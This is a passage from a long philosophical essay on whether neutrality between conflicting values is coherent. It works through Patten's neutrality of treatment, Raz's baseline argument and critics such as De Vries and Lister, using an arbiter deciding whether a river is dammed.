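# Neutrality Between Conflicting Values: Whether It Is Coherent, and What It Takes for Granted

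## The question and the terms it needs

Neutrality, in moral and political philosophy, is the idea of not favouring one of several conflicting aims. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as a demand that the state not take sides between its citizens' ideas of how to live. The same demand can apply to anyone with power over a matter that other people disagree about, such as a judge, a university or a charity with one grant to give. Neutrality is appealing because people with opposed moral views would usually rather submit to an umpire than to each other. It is less clear whether the demand makes sense. There may be no fully neutral way to act, and no reason to be neutral that doesn't already favour one side.

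### The river

Anna wants to keep a river wild. Ben wants to dam it. Carla wants Anna's plan to fail, whatever it is. An arbiter who cares equally about all three has the authority to decide. What could she do?

If the arbiter leaves the river alone, Anna gets everything she asked for and Ben and Carla get nothing. If the arbiter approves the dam, Ben and Carla succeed and Anna fails. Anna also loses if the dam is smaller, because a river with a small dam on it isn't wild. Postponing the decision gives Anna what she wants for as long as the delay lasts, because the river stays wild. Money might help with Ben if he mainly cares about electricity and the arbiter can find it elsewhere, but it won't help if he cares about this dam on this river. The arbiter has nothing to offer that would settle the conflict between Anna and Carla. Theirs is a direct collision, a conflict in which one party's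 success is the other's failure and no extra resources could satisfy both.

She might toss a coin. If the river stays wild with probability *p*, Anna's chance of success is *p*, while Ben's and Carla's are both 1 − *p*, so a fair coin is the only lottery that gives all three the same chance. But tossing a coin gives no weight to anything they told her about the river. If she goes by majority instead, the dam wins two to one, even though Carla, one of the two, has no opinion about dams and would defend the river if Anna asked for the dam.

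### Aims, values and respect

An aim is anything a person or group is trying to bring about on moral grounds or as part of a good life. Ben's dam is an aim if he thinks the valley's households need the power. Carla's case is harder. She has an aim if she believes that Anna once wronged the valley and deserves to lose, but if she just enjoys seeing Anna lose, she has one only on a generous reading of "a good life". The generous reading is the better starting point, because a definition that excluded Carla would settle a difficult question by choice of words.

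A conception of the good is a person's whole view of what makes a life or a world good, and a person's aims usually grow out of it. Anna may believe, as some people do according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), that parts of the natural world would have value even if no human being had ever existed. If so, she does not see the river as merely something she wants, and she may well object to an arbiter who records her view as "Anna's preference" and weighs it against Ben's.

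Value pluralism is the thesis that there are several basic values, that they can conflict, and that no single value or ranking settles every conflict. Monists hold that there is one ultimate value, such as pleasure, and that everything else is good only so far as it contributes to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives one argument for pluralism that starts from regret. Someone who has chosen rightly can still reasonably regret what she gave up, which would be strange if she had merely chosen more of a single value over less of it. An official who dams a river to heat homes, and is sorry about the river, seems to be responding to two values. The philosopher James Griffin accepts several basic values but denies that they must therefore resist comparison. The last claim in the definition, that no ranking settles every conflict, is stronger than the rest,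 and only that claim could leave the arbiter without a ranking to apply.

Equal respect is the principle that every person has the same moral standing and that people owe one another treatment that acknowledges it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), Immanuel Kant was the first major Western philosopher to put respect for persons at the centre of moral theory. He described a duty to acknowledge each person's claim to moral equality, which doesn't require admiring them. A judge who hears a habitual thief as carefully as she hears a bishop respects them equally, even if she thinks much better of one of them. Whether respect for a person extends to that person's views is a separate question, and much of the argument from respect to neutrality depends on the answer.

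Perfectionism is the view that an authority may promote ways of life because they are good. A ministry acts on perfectionist grounds if it subsidises opera because opera is worth having, whether or not the voters enjoy it. The definition in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Perfectionism* (2022) also allows the state to discourage conceptions of the good that are worthless or bad. A perfectionist arbiter would decide between the wild river and the dam by asking which makes for better lives, or a better world.

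Perfectionism is compatible with pluralism and with a limited form of neutrality. A perfectionist can believe in many good and incompatible ways of living, as Joseph Raz, a leading liberal perfectionist, did. Steven Wall has formulated a neutrality principle for perfectionists. It holds that when a society contains adherents of two ideals, and neither ideal can be rationally ranked above the other, a state that promotes the good should be neutral in its support of them. Such a state could still favour good ideals over bad ones.

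### Neighbouring ideas

Several other words overlap in meaning with "neutral", and arguments about neutrality go wrong when one of them replaces it unnoticed.

Impartiality is the concept closest to neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial in some respect, with regard to some group, if and only if her actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. Calling someone impartial therefore tells us very little unless we specify the respect and the group. A professor with five children may care for all five alike and also choose between job candidates purely on merit; she is impartial in both cases but is doing quite different things. Neutrality needs similar details, but it concerns aims, whereas Gert's definition concerns people. Suppose the arbiter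 protects the river because she finds wilderness precious, and would have ruled the same way if Ben had asked instead. She is impartial between Anna and Ben but not neutral between their aims, since she has entirely taken Anna's side of the question.

Fairness depends on what each party is due. The same article gives the example of a parent who has an heirloom to give to one of two sons, Bill and Phil, and has promised it to Phil several times. Tossing a coin would be impartial and neutral between the sons' wishes, but it would ignore the claim that the promises gave Phil. If the arbiter had signed an agreement with Ben last year, she would wrong him in the same way by tossing a coin.

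An indifferent official might toss the same coin just to finish sooner, and nobody watching could tell him from an arbiter who cares about all three. Philosophers met this difficulty with the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge whose verdicts are supposed to fix what is right. Roderick Firth gave this judge no particular interests and no emotions, to rule out bias. Critics answered that such a person sounds deeply indifferent, and doubted that anyone should trust her moral judgement. People who hope for neutrality want a judge who cares about everyone equally, and equality alone doesn't ensure this, because a judge who cares about nobody also treats everyone's interests equally.

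According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, to tolerate a practice is to think it wrong but have reasons for putting up with it; someone who has no objection is indifferent or approves. A king who believes that the dissenters in his realm are damned, but lets them worship, is tolerant but far from neutral.

Relativism is a doctrine about morality itself. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) distinguishes meta-ethical relativists, who hold that there is no single true or most justified morality, from normative relativists, who hold that it is wrong to pass judgement on, or interfere with, the practices of people who have adopted a different morality. The arbiter can reject both views. She may be certain that Ben is mistaken about the dam and still think that her office forbids her to rule on that ground. Pluralists needn't be relativists either, since they accept that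 there are rational constraints on what can count as a moral value, as Weinstock (1998) notes in *Moral pluralism*. Normative relativism would guide the arbiter poorly, though it sounds rather like neutrality. It is hard to say what not interfering would mean when there is one river and only she can make the decision.

### From religious peace to liberal theory

The modern debate grew out of the religious conflicts that followed the Reformation. In the Peace of Augsburg (1555), groups of roughly equal power settled for coexistence, an arrangement only as stable as the balance of power between them. Under the Edict of Nantes (1598), a dominant authority allowed a minority to live by its own faith, on the authority's terms. Philosophers later looked for principled arguments for toleration. Pierre Bayle argued in 1686 that a "natural light" of practical reason reveals certain moral truths to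 every sincere person, including atheists, and that no religious truth can override them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the first attempt at a universally valid argument for toleration. In 1689, John Locke confined the state to its citizens' civil interests and left the care of souls to the individual and God, but he did not extend toleration to Catholics and atheists. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) extended the argument beyond religion to unconventional ways of living in general.

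According to Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003), defenders of neutrality regard it as the appropriate generalisation of religious tolerance. They hold that just as a state should not favour a church, it should not favour any other view of what makes life worthwhile. Several liberal philosophers built theories around this idea in the 1970s and 1980s. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which principles people would choose in an "original position", where nobody knows their place in society or their conception of the good. The other standard statements of the case for neutrality are Ronald Dworkin's essay "Liberalism" (1978), Bruce Ackerman's *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980) and Charles Larmore's *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987).

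Most of the critics were liberals too. Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), combined liberalism with perfectionism, as Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, and warned that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of our culture. George Sher argued in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997) that governments may try to promote the good just as legitimately as private individuals may. Arneson subtitled his own essay "An Autopsy". By 2012 even a defender, Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, thought that the rejection of neutrality was quickly becoming the consensus among political philosophers, and he noted that Rawls and Dworkin had both played the idea down in their later work. He was probably too gloomy, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on perfectionism, in its 2017 revision, still treats the principle of state neutrality as very much in dispute.

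### Three tests of coherence

The two sides have not always been arguing about the same thing, which is part of the trouble. Arneson's autopsy appeared in Wall and Klosko's anthology *Perfectionism and Neutrality*. In the same volume, Gerald Gaus, in an essay also called *Liberal Neutrality*, complained that most political philosophers seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, but that there is considerable confusion about what it is. The question of whether neutrality is coherent contains at least three questions, and a version of neutrality may do well on one and badly on another.

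1. Definition: can anyone define neutrality so that some available act satisfies it?
2. Collision: can an arbiter carry it out when aims directly collide?
3. Justification: can she justify it without relying on one of the contested aims?

Some definitions rule out every act. If neutrality means making no difference to anybody's prospects, the arbiter fails whatever she does, because refusing to decide also settles what happens to the river. She can rescue the definition by picking a baseline, a situation against which to measure help and hindrance. But then she has to defend the baseline, and "the river as it is now" suits Anna much better than Ben. A definition can also be too permissive. If "neutral" only means sincerely trying to be even-handed, a sincere arbiter may do anything. A useful definition has to permit some acts and rule out others. The main candidates are based variously on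 an authority's aims, its reasons, the effects of its decisions and how it treats people, and they permit different acts.

Neutrality is harder to maintain in a collision. If it means equal success for every party, a town with one hall and two choirs can achieve it with a timetable. No outcome at the river can, since Carla succeeds exactly when Anna fails. Equal chances are still possible, as the coin shows, and so is an equal hearing, but it is far from obvious that people who ask for a neutral arbiter are hoping for these. If Anna loses the toss, she gets no part of the wild river she wanted, and the even odds may be little comfort to her.

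Anna may also ask why the arbiter tossed a coin at all. The natural answer is "Because each of you has an equal claim to pursue your own aims." But that reason concerns people and their pursuits, and Anna may think that the river matters whether or not anybody pursues anything. Thomas Nagel made a related objection to Rawls in 1973. He argued that the original position looks neutral but presupposes a liberal, individualistic conception of the good, according to which the best anyone can wish for is to follow his own path unhindered, within the limits of other people's rights.

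Patten answers this kind of objection by conceding most of it. Some philosophers place neutrality "upstream" of other values, as a master principle that constrains every other justification, and Nagel's objection applies directly to their view. Patten places it "downstream". He starts from values he does not claim are neutral and derives from them a duty to be neutral within a limited area. Similarly, the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway purely to keep its friendship with Sweden, and it would still be neutral. Patten starts from the value of a fair opportunity for self-determination, by which he means pursuing whatever conception of the good one actually has. This value gives the state a pro tanto reason to be neutral, meaning a reason that has real weight but can be outweighed by others. It also implies that the state owes no neutrality to conceptions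 of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination, so Carla's would probably be excluded before the arbiter began.

This is a reasonable defence of neutrality as a policy, but accepting it means giving up on a standpoint that takes no side anywhere. Whether it passes the test of justification depends on who is in the dispute. An appeal to self-determination favours neither side when both people value running their own lives. But a religious order that sees self-determination as a temptation to resist would have good grounds for saying that Patten had ruled against it from the start.

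## Neutral aims, reasons, effects and treatment

Suppose the arbiter approves Ben's dam because the valley is short of electricity. Anna calls the decision biased and the arbiter calls it neutral. They could both be right, since Anna is thinking of what happened to the river and the arbiter is thinking of her own reasons. Patten's formula for policy-making helps to separate claims like these. In it, a state with intentions I adopts a policy P and expects it to have effects E. "Intentions" covers both the result the state wants and its basic reason for acting, so four things might be neutral: the intended result, the reason, the policy and its effects.

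| Sense | Part of the formula | An authority breaches it if |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality of aim | I (the result it wants) | it acts in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful |
| Neutrality of justification | I (its basic reason) | its reason includes a judgement that one conception of the good is better than another |
| Neutrality of treatment | P | it gives one conception of the good more help, or more hindrance, than it gives the rivals |
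| Neutrality of effect | E | its policy makes one conception more or less successful, measured from a baseline, and it does nothing elsewhere to make up the difference |

An authority's aim and its justification usually go together, but one can be neutral when the other is not. An official might subsidise the majority church to help it grow because he thinks a growing church will keep the peace. He breaches neutrality of aim because he wants one religion to succeed, but not neutrality of justification, because he has formed no opinion about whether the religion is any good. De Vries (2020), in *Against hands-on neutrality*, reports that neutrality of justification is still the kind philosophers most widely defend.

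### Neutral reasons for an unequal policy

Patten thinks that neutrality of justification permits too much, and his main example is an established church. Suppose legislators have no idea whether the majority religion is true or valuable. They establish it because they expect many citizens to respect the state more if it shares their religion, and a respected state can govern more effectively. Their reason for wanting effective government has nothing to do with the merits of any religion, so on Patten's reading they satisfy both neutrality of justification and neutrality of aim. But they have clearly departed from neutrality by giving one religion an official status that the others lack.

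The arbiter has a similar freedom at the river, because both sides have permitted reasons. She can cite electricity and jobs if she wants the dam, or clean drinking water and the cost of concrete if she doesn't. The restriction also limits Anna more than Ben. Ben can give the arbiter his real argument, which is that the valley's households need power. If Anna's real argument is that a wild river is valuable whether or not anybody benefits from it, the arbiter probably can't use that argument, because it belongs to Anna's conception of the good, and Anna would do better to talk about drinking water.

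### Unequal effects of ordinary liberties

Patten takes from Raz two ways of measuring how successful a conception of the good is. One is popularity, the number of people who hold it. The other is what Patten calls realizability, how easily people can pursue and achieve it. The two can move in opposite directions. If building the dam turned half the valley into conservationists, an arbiter who measured popularity would have to say that the dam had helped Anna's cause, even though it had made her aim impossible to realize, at least on this river.

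Almost no policy has equal effects on either measure. When the law protects basic liberties, boring and unpopular ways of life do worse than they would if the law locked people into them. A fair distribution of wealth makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Under neutrality of effect, a state can offset such results with other policies, but liberals do not think they owe a dull sect compensation for the members it loses because of freedom of religion. Patten infers that liberals don't accept a general duty to be neutral in effect.

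A defender of neutrality therefore faces a dilemma. She must accept some state churches as neutral if she judges policies by the reasons for them, or count freedom of conscience as a breach of neutrality if she judges policies by their effects.

### Equal help

Patten responds by looking at what the state contributes. He says a state "accommodates" a conception of the good if it adopts a policy that, combined with whatever else people need, can be expected to make that conception more successful. Neutrality of treatment requires the state to accommodate rival conceptions equally, however successful they turn out to be. The proposal depends on being able to measure help without measuring its results, and Patten gives three examples to show that this is often easy.

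In the first, a philanthropist is dividing £100,000 between two worthy projects, a clinic and a library. The clinic would need £70,000 to do as well as the library would with £30,000. She could follow a rule of equal success and give them those amounts, or a rule of equal help and give each £50,000.

Patten's next example is a state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%. It seems natural to say that the state is less accommodating to the rival, even if it only wants revenue, thinks neither way of life better, and causes no one to switch. So a state can treat ways of life unequally with neutral intentions and no effect on their popularity. The example doesn't quite separate treatment from realizability, however, since a higher tax makes a way of life more expensive to pursue.

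Patten's example is a playing field. A local authority that used to prohibit team sports there now lets any group sign up to play the sport of its choice. Many people in the area want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket. The softball players soon have their games. The cricketers have the same right to the field but are still too few to get a match together. Patten considers the policy neutral, even though it has made softball much easier to play and cricket hardly any easier.

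Patten describes three strategies a state could use to treat conceptions of the good equally. Under "privatization", the state makes general rules for everyone and otherwise stays out of the goods and activities that particular ways of life depend on. His examples are basic liberties, the separation of church and state, and the ordinary market. Someone with rare tastes may do badly in a market but can't complain that anybody wrote its rules against them. Patten calls this the purest strategy, though he thinks a state will sometimes have good reason to use another.

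"Generic entanglement" means providing things that are useful in almost every way of life. A city fire brigade that protects a synagogue helps Judaism, but it also protects the mosque and the chess club, and all of them presumably value the service. Schools and hospitals are less purely generic, but Patten thinks they have a common core that people of very different convictions can use, such as the general knowledge children need as citizens.

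A state that follows the strategy of "evenhandedness" helps particular ways of life, but tries to help each to a similar extent. For example, a town that builds a skateboard park would also try to provide a skating rink, a swimming pool and squash courts. This strategy is the most ambitious and has attracted most of the criticism. Patten needs it for the claims of minority cultures, because courts and parliaments have to use some language, so a state can't stay out of language as easily as it can stay out of religion.

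### Whether equal help is a kind of equal effect

Patten developed these ideas in his book *Equal Recognition* (2014). Lister's *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights* (2015) questioned whether equal treatment is distinct from equal effect. Lister points out that an effect is the difference a policy makes compared with some alternative. Laws against assault help the weak more than the strong compared with having no such laws, but that doesn't make them biased. Patten can say that basic liberties have unequal effects only because he compares them with a regime that locks people into their present ways of life. A defender of neutral effects could choose a better baseline, though the next section explains why that choice is not easy.

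In the book, Patten also measures how accommodating a policy is against a baseline, a society in which everyone has a fair opportunity for self-determination. Lister therefore suspects that neutrality of treatment is a version of neutrality of effect that counts only a policy's direct effects and disregards background facts like the shortage of cricketers.

Patten (2015), in *Equal Recognition: A Reply to Four Critics*, does little to dispute this. He notes that Lister hasn't specified a baseline that would make the two coincide, and says that even if there is one, the disagreement may be only about terminology. In that case, he would have picked out and named one variant of neutrality of effect, and argued that it escapes the objections to the others. That seems fair, but it makes the contrast between inputs and outputs less important than it looked in the example of the philanthropist,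 because somebody still has to decide which effects of a policy count against it.

Lister has another doubt about measuring inputs. Suppose the philanthropist is choosing between two primary schools that need money for extracurricular activities, one in a rich neighbourhood, where the parents can easily raise plenty, and the other in a poor one. If she gives them the same amount, it's not obvious that she has treated them equally in any sense that matters. Lister concludes that we need a theory of justice to decide which equalities count. Patten answers that neutrality of treatment applies to conceptions of the good, and that he assumes a theory of what people are owed. He could presumably say that the two schools have much the same aims and differ only in money, so the problem is one of fair shares.

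That answer works only if fair shares and equal help can be distinguished, and some of Patten's critics think they can't. De Vries reports that Denise Réaume returned to the playing field example and argued that if equal support lets the softball players get a game but leaves the cricketers without one, the local government may owe the cricketers something extra. It might sponsor a "Cricket Appreciation Day" picnic, or host a match between visiting teams to attract new players. Others have made the same argument about languages. A school is a "lumpy" good, which people can't usefully buy in small pieces, so equal funding per head may pay for schools in the majority's language but not for even one in a minority's.

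Patten anticipated some of this in 2012. He thinks most people would agree that an authority that opens a field to every sport isn't taking sides, even if it knows which sport will flourish. People with a fair share of resources, he argues, should take responsibility for having aims that are unpopular or hard to achieve. He also mentions the obvious objection that a bystander who lets a bully hit someone weaker can hardly claim to have stayed neutral. He accepts that neutrality of treatment depends on a "resourcist" theory of justice, which requires fair shares of resources but not equal success in using them. Someone who rejects that theory has no particular reason to accept his version of neutrality.

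Jonathan Quong used the idea of responsibility against Patten in the 2015 exchange. They disagreed about the Tuesday worshippers, an imaginary group who, under fair conditions, take up a religion that requires them to have Tuesdays free. Quong thought that they should bear the burden of their choice, like anyone else with an expensive taste. Patten replied that what matters is whether conditions are fair when people make the claim, and that they are not fair if the state arranges the working week around other religions and ignores this one. He thought the worshippers would be asking for too much only if they wanted more than their numbers justified. On Patten's view, responsibility for one's aims presupposes neutral treatment and so can't be a reason for refusing it.

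### Equal treatment for a biased reason

Routledge later published a collection of responses to the book, and Patten answered the contributors in *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy* (2017). In her contribution, "Neutrality of what?", Chiara Cordelli argues that neutrality of treatment has the same weaknesses Patten found in its competitors. She imagines a state that, on the basis of a doctrine she names "Divine Egalitarianism", refuses to accommodate any conception of the good. This state treats every way of life alike, but an atheist could reasonably say that it had taken sides, because it acts on a contested view about the divine. Anyone who looks only at P in Patten's formula will miss the role of that view.

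Cordelli prefers neutrality of justification and thinks it can deal with the state church. Political institutions belong to all citizens, so it would be wrong for some of them to put their own religious symbols on those institutions without justifying it to the rest. This helps but may not be enough, because the legislators in Patten's example can offer a justification based on public order, without appealing to religious truth. Cordelli would have to show that the other citizens could reasonably reject it.

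Lister draws a more modest conclusion from the same example. If neutral reasons are compatible with a state church, they are not sufficient for neutrality, but they may still be necessary. The equal treatment of religions could be one of the public reasons that legislators have to weigh, and others will sometimes outweigh it. Patten replies that philosophers may use "neutral" in that way, but they will then need another word for the difference that interests him, between a state that favours some religions and a state that tries not to.

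Lister also asks what would stop a perfectionist from adopting Patten's theory. She could agree that a state should treat conceptions of the good equally, relative to a baseline of just institutions, and then define justice as a fair opportunity to flourish. If she thinks meaningful work is a large part of a good life, she will judge an economy partly by how widely it offers the chance to do such work. She needn't force anyone to take it. Since Patten doesn't require the basis of his theory to be neutral, he can't object that the basis of hers is controversial.

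Patten objects that the perfectionist would be unfair to people who, rightly or wrongly, care more about leisure than about meaningful work. They may end up with fewer resources and opportunities than they would have in a society that accommodated both preferences equally. The perfectionist may hope to change their minds, but some will keep their preference and be worse off. In the 2012 article, he adds that they can lose even if the policy mostly works, because as other people abandon a discouraged way of life, it becomes more expensive for those who remain, and its institutions decline. These losses are real, but the perfectionist can still deny that they are unfair, because she doesn't agree that fairness depends on the aims people happen to have.

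Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed another sense of neutrality in the Routledge volume. A state has dispositional neutrality only if it is disposed to treat citizens with different conceptions of the good alike in relevantly similar situations. Suppose a town holds its meetings in the majority's language, but would have used the minority's language if the numbers had been reversed. Its policy accommodates one group better than the other, but the town may have no bias towards either. An arbiter could be neutral in this sense even in the river dispute, if she approves the dam but would have protected the river had the facts favoured Anna to the same degree. However, it is hard to say what makes two situations relevantly similar. If the arbiter thinks that wilderness matters less than electricity, she may never regard a situation in which Anna deserves to win as similar.

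### Who pays for equal treatment

Evenhandedness costs money, and much of De Vries's case against it concerns taxpayers. He uses "hands-on neutrality" for any theory that requires a state to equalise the benefits its policies give to different conceptions of the good. Such theories include Patten's, under which people receive equal resources per head, and those like Réaume's, under which they receive equal benefit. De Vries argues that all of them fail to respect the moral equality of citizens.

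Suppose a taxpayer dislikes every sport. If her town builds a football field because it is an effective and efficient way to reduce obesity, she has no complaint about paying for it, since governments have a duty to help people live healthy lives. But if the town then builds tennis courts purely to compensate the tennis players, she is paying to even things out between two groups of sports enthusiasts, with money she might have spent on binoculars for birdwatching. Her interest in living her own life is as legitimate as theirs. Patten should recognise this complaint, because he himself argues that a town with an expensive lacrosse facility, and nothing comparable for anybody else, would be forcing people to subsidise other people's sporting preferences.

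One could compensate the birdwatcher too. De Vries replies that a state can't afford to compensate everyone, and he estimates the cost for a town of 25,000 people that builds a $360,000 skateboard park. If 1,000 of them are skateboarders, the town has spent $360 on each. Spending the same amount on each of the 14,000 residents who play other sports would cost $5,040,000. He sets aside 1,000 people whose aims are intolerable, and the remaining 9,000 would cost another $3,240,000. The total compensation is 23 times the price of the park, and the town would have to do this again for every policy with unequal benefits. The estimate assumes that no existing policy already favours the other residents, which is rather unlikely, but the true figure could be much smaller and still be unaffordable.

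De Vries also doesn't think a state should compensate only some people. He imagines a family with young triplets that can no longer afford its car and has to buy everyone a bicycle. One child has always wanted a bicycle, but the other two dislike cycling. The parents would like to compensate both, but they can afford only one more present, and only by cutting the children's pocket money. If they bought roller skates for one, they couldn't justify it to the other, who would have less money and no present. It would be fairer to buy no skates.

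Patten had already rejected a similar argument about languages in his 2015 reply. He wrote that if a state can't give official status to every minority's language, recognising only the majority's language is no fairer than recognising the majority's and a few others. De Vries could answer that the state needs the majority's language to do its work, just as the family needs the bicycles, while the extra languages are recognised only as compensation. Whether that is true depends on the case.

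De Vries's own view is that people have no claim to compensation when the state uses the best means to a legitimate end. If the best way to feed the hungry in some neighbourhood is to subsidise a Sikh soup kitchen, he finds it odd to say that the state owes something to the other religions. He says much the same about a state that promotes art-house films because they are the most effective way to interest people in high culture. Ballet enthusiasts can't complain of favouritism, because the state would have promoted ballet if ballet had worked better. (Where two policies would serve the public equally well, he recommends a lottery.)

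His objection is persuasive against compensation, at least when it comes out of taxes, but less so against neutrality of treatment as a whole. A state that taxes one way of life at 15% and another at 25% doesn't have to compensate anybody, since it could charge everyone the same rate. De Vries would agree that a state should repeal an unjustified policy, but that leaves open why the two rates are unjustified, and the natural explanation is that they treat people's aims unequally. The argument about ballet is also awkward because legislators who establish the majority's church for the sake of public order could use it, saying that they would have established a different church if it had been the larger one. De Vries might reply that a state church is a bad means to public order, or an immoral one. But if it is immoral because it favours one religion, he is relying on something like Patten's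 principle.

### Equal treatment at the river

The arbiter can easily equalise some of the help she gives Anna and Ben. She can give them the same amount of time to speak, and pay for an engineer for Ben and an ecologist for Anna. But she can't equalise the permit. Patten's playing field worked as an example because access to a field doesn't guarantee a game, which also depends on the number of players. At the river, the permit and the money are almost all Ben needs to get his dam. An equal right to build is useless to Anna, who wants nobody to build.

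Patten's strategies help only in some circumstances. The arbiter could follow privatization and auction the river under the same rules for everyone, but Anna would then have to outbid everyone in the valley who wants cheap electricity. Generic entanglement would give her and Ben the same flood warnings but would not settle their dispute. Evenhandedness is more promising if there is a second river nearby, because the arbiter could dam one and protect the other. That might satisfy Anna if she cares about wild rivers in general, but not if she cares about this one.

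## When one plan defeats another

Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), repeats a joke in which Francis I of France assures Emperor Charles V that he wants whatever his brother Charles wants, which is Milan. Kant used the joke against philosophers who thought that the pursuit of happiness could be a moral law for everyone because everyone desires happiness. People who want the same thing needn't agree about anything. Each person wants his own happiness, just as Francis wanted Milan for himself, and Kant thought it impossible to find a law that would harmonize all such desires.

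An arbiter who promised both kings equal help in getting what they wanted would have the same problem. She might be sincere, but it isn't obvious what she could do.

### Scarcity and direct collision

Some conflicts over a single thing are easier to resolve than this one. Two farmers who need the same well in a dry summer are competing for a scarce resource, and a second well would satisfy them both. If Francis had wanted only the income of a rich duchy, Charles might have found him another one. But if each king wants to rule Milan itself, their aims conflict directly, and no gift to either will let both succeed. One can tell the two kinds of conflict apart by asking whether both parties could succeed if the arbiter had unlimited means. The parties may not know the answer until someone offers them a substitute.

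In *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Iwasa (2010) focuses mainly on scarcity. He says that an issue of neutrality arises when the state has to divide limited goods and services, and that many such issues would disappear if it could meet everyone's needs and desires. This is true of disputes over wells, but it doesn't fit one of his own examples, in which some people want the freedom to become priests and others want to live in an atheist society. Building more seminaries would satisfy the would-be priests but make things worse for the atheists.

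An arbiter dividing a scarce resource also has more time to correct a mistake. If she gives one farmer too little water this week, she can give him more next week, but she can't make it up to Anna after the dam is built.

### Raz's argument from the baseline

Raz's chapter on neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* has a section titled "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality", and he defines neutrality strictly. The legal philosopher Leslie Green remarked that Rawls and Dworkin sometimes seem to mean little more by neutrality than impartiality or fairness. Raz, by contrast, defines it only for contests in which one party's loss is another's gain. On his definition, a person is neutral only if she can affect the parties' fortunes, helps or hinders them equally, and does so for reasons that depend on the effect being equal. Raz calls this "principled neutrality". If she affects the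 parties equally for some other reason, she has only "by-product neutrality".

The requirement about reasons helps with a difficulty that the philosopher Leszek Kolakowski raised. Alan Montefiore, who edited the collection *Neutrality and Impartiality* (1975), had defined neutrality as doing one's best to help or hinder the parties equally. Sadurski (1990), in *Neutrality of Law Towards Religion*, recounts Kolakowski's reply that a state could then sell arms to both sides in a war, to prolong it and weaken them both, and still count as neutral. On Raz's definition, this state would have by-product neutrality at most. Kolakowski himself thought that being neutral means deliberately acting so as not to influence the outcome.

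In a direct collision, these definitions differ less than one might expect. Suppose Anna's baseline chance of success is *a* and Ben's is 1 − *a*, because one of them has to win. If the arbiter raises Anna's chance by *d*, she lowers Ben's by *d*. The effects are equal only if *d* = −*d*, so *d* must be zero. The arbiter therefore helps Anna and Ben equally only if she leaves their chances unchanged, as Kolakowski recommends. (If both parties can lose, she can also hinder them equally, for example by giving Milan to a third prince.) Whether she is neutral then depends on what their baseline chances were.

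Raz's argument, as Iwasa reports it, has these steps:

1. A person is neutral in a conflict only if she helps or hinders the parties to an equal degree.
2. Whether an act helps a party, hinders it or does neither depends on the baseline against which one judges the act.
3. There are always different baselines, and they lead to conflicting judgements.
4. There are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to the others.
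5. So there are no rational grounds for saying which act is neutral.

Raz's example is Uruguay's position in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no commercial relations with either country, but it might have been able to establish them with either. Imagine that Uruguay could supply a commodity useful to both armies, and that Somalia is short of it while Ethiopia has plenty. Raz asks whether Uruguay is neutral if it sends nothing. To use invented figures, suppose that a shipment to Somalia would raise its chance of victory from 40% to 50%.

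| | Baseline: no trade, as before the war | Baseline: trade with any country that needs the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Uruguay sends nothing | No change for either side, so neutral | Somalia loses ten points and Ethiopia gains ten, so not neutral |
| Uruguay supplies Somalia | Somalia gains ten points and Ethiopia loses ten, so not neutral | No change for either side, so neutral |

Raz points out that, as neutrality is commonly understood, Uruguay would breach it by starting to supply militarily useful goods after the war began. So ordinary usage supports the baseline of no trade. But someone who thinks that Uruguay hinders Somalia by not helping has to draw the opposite conclusion, and an appeal to usage won't persuade him.

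The argument makes judgements about neutrality arbitrary only where people can reasonably disagree about what would or should have happened without the third party, as they can about the river. By contrast, Uruguay would not be neutral on any sensible baseline if it bombed Addis Ababa.

### The father and the two children

Raz also discusses Montefiore's example of a father whose two quarrelling children each ask for his support. The older child is stronger and more resourceful, so she will win whether he stays out of it or helps them both equally. Montefiore observed that this may look like a very odd form of neutrality to the weaker child.

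Raz uses the quarrel to argue that neutrality and fairness are separate ideas. He holds that it is sometimes unfair to act neutrally, and that in such cases there isn't even a prima facie reason to be neutral. This seems right about the father, but it assumes that we know which of his options is neutral, and the case of Uruguay was supposed to make us doubt that we can know this sort of thing. One could also treat the quarrel as another conflict of baselines. The father's staying out of it has no effect compared with how things would go if he were out of the house, but it lets the older child keep her advantage compared with an even contest. Perhaps Raz would say that the father is neutral by the usual baseline, and that the weaker child has no reason to care about that baseline.

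Sofianopoulos (1995), in *Three Views of Political Philosophizing and the Idea of State Neutrality*, thinks the example misleads us because it is about a family. We expect a parent to protect a weaker child, so the father violates our idea of parenthood, and we mistake this for a violation of neutrality. People rarely claim that a neutral country should help the weaker side in a war to even the odds, though Sofianopoulos admits in a note that some did claim this about the United Nations during the Yugoslav wars. He concludes that even in international relations "neutral" has no single meaning, and that philosophers would do better to discuss state "constraint".

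His diagnosis doesn't fully resolve the case of the weaker child, since the same complaint arises where no parent is involved. *Pretending to be Wise*, an essay criticising people who try to seem wise by refusing to take sides, describes a playground where the teachers don't care who started a fight, which suits bullies. The essay also quotes the educator Paulo Freire, who wrote that washing one's hands of a conflict between the powerful and the powerless amounts to siding with the powerful. But these teachers both leave the stronger child with the advantage and ignore evidence about who is to blame. They could correct the second fault without trying to make the children equally strong.

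To avoid this problem, Montefiore considered treating neutrality as possible only when neither party is clearly stronger at the start. He saw that this would make the possibility of neutrality depend on complicated and rather subjective assessments. It would also rule out neutrality in most of the conflicts where people ask for it.

### Expectations as a baseline

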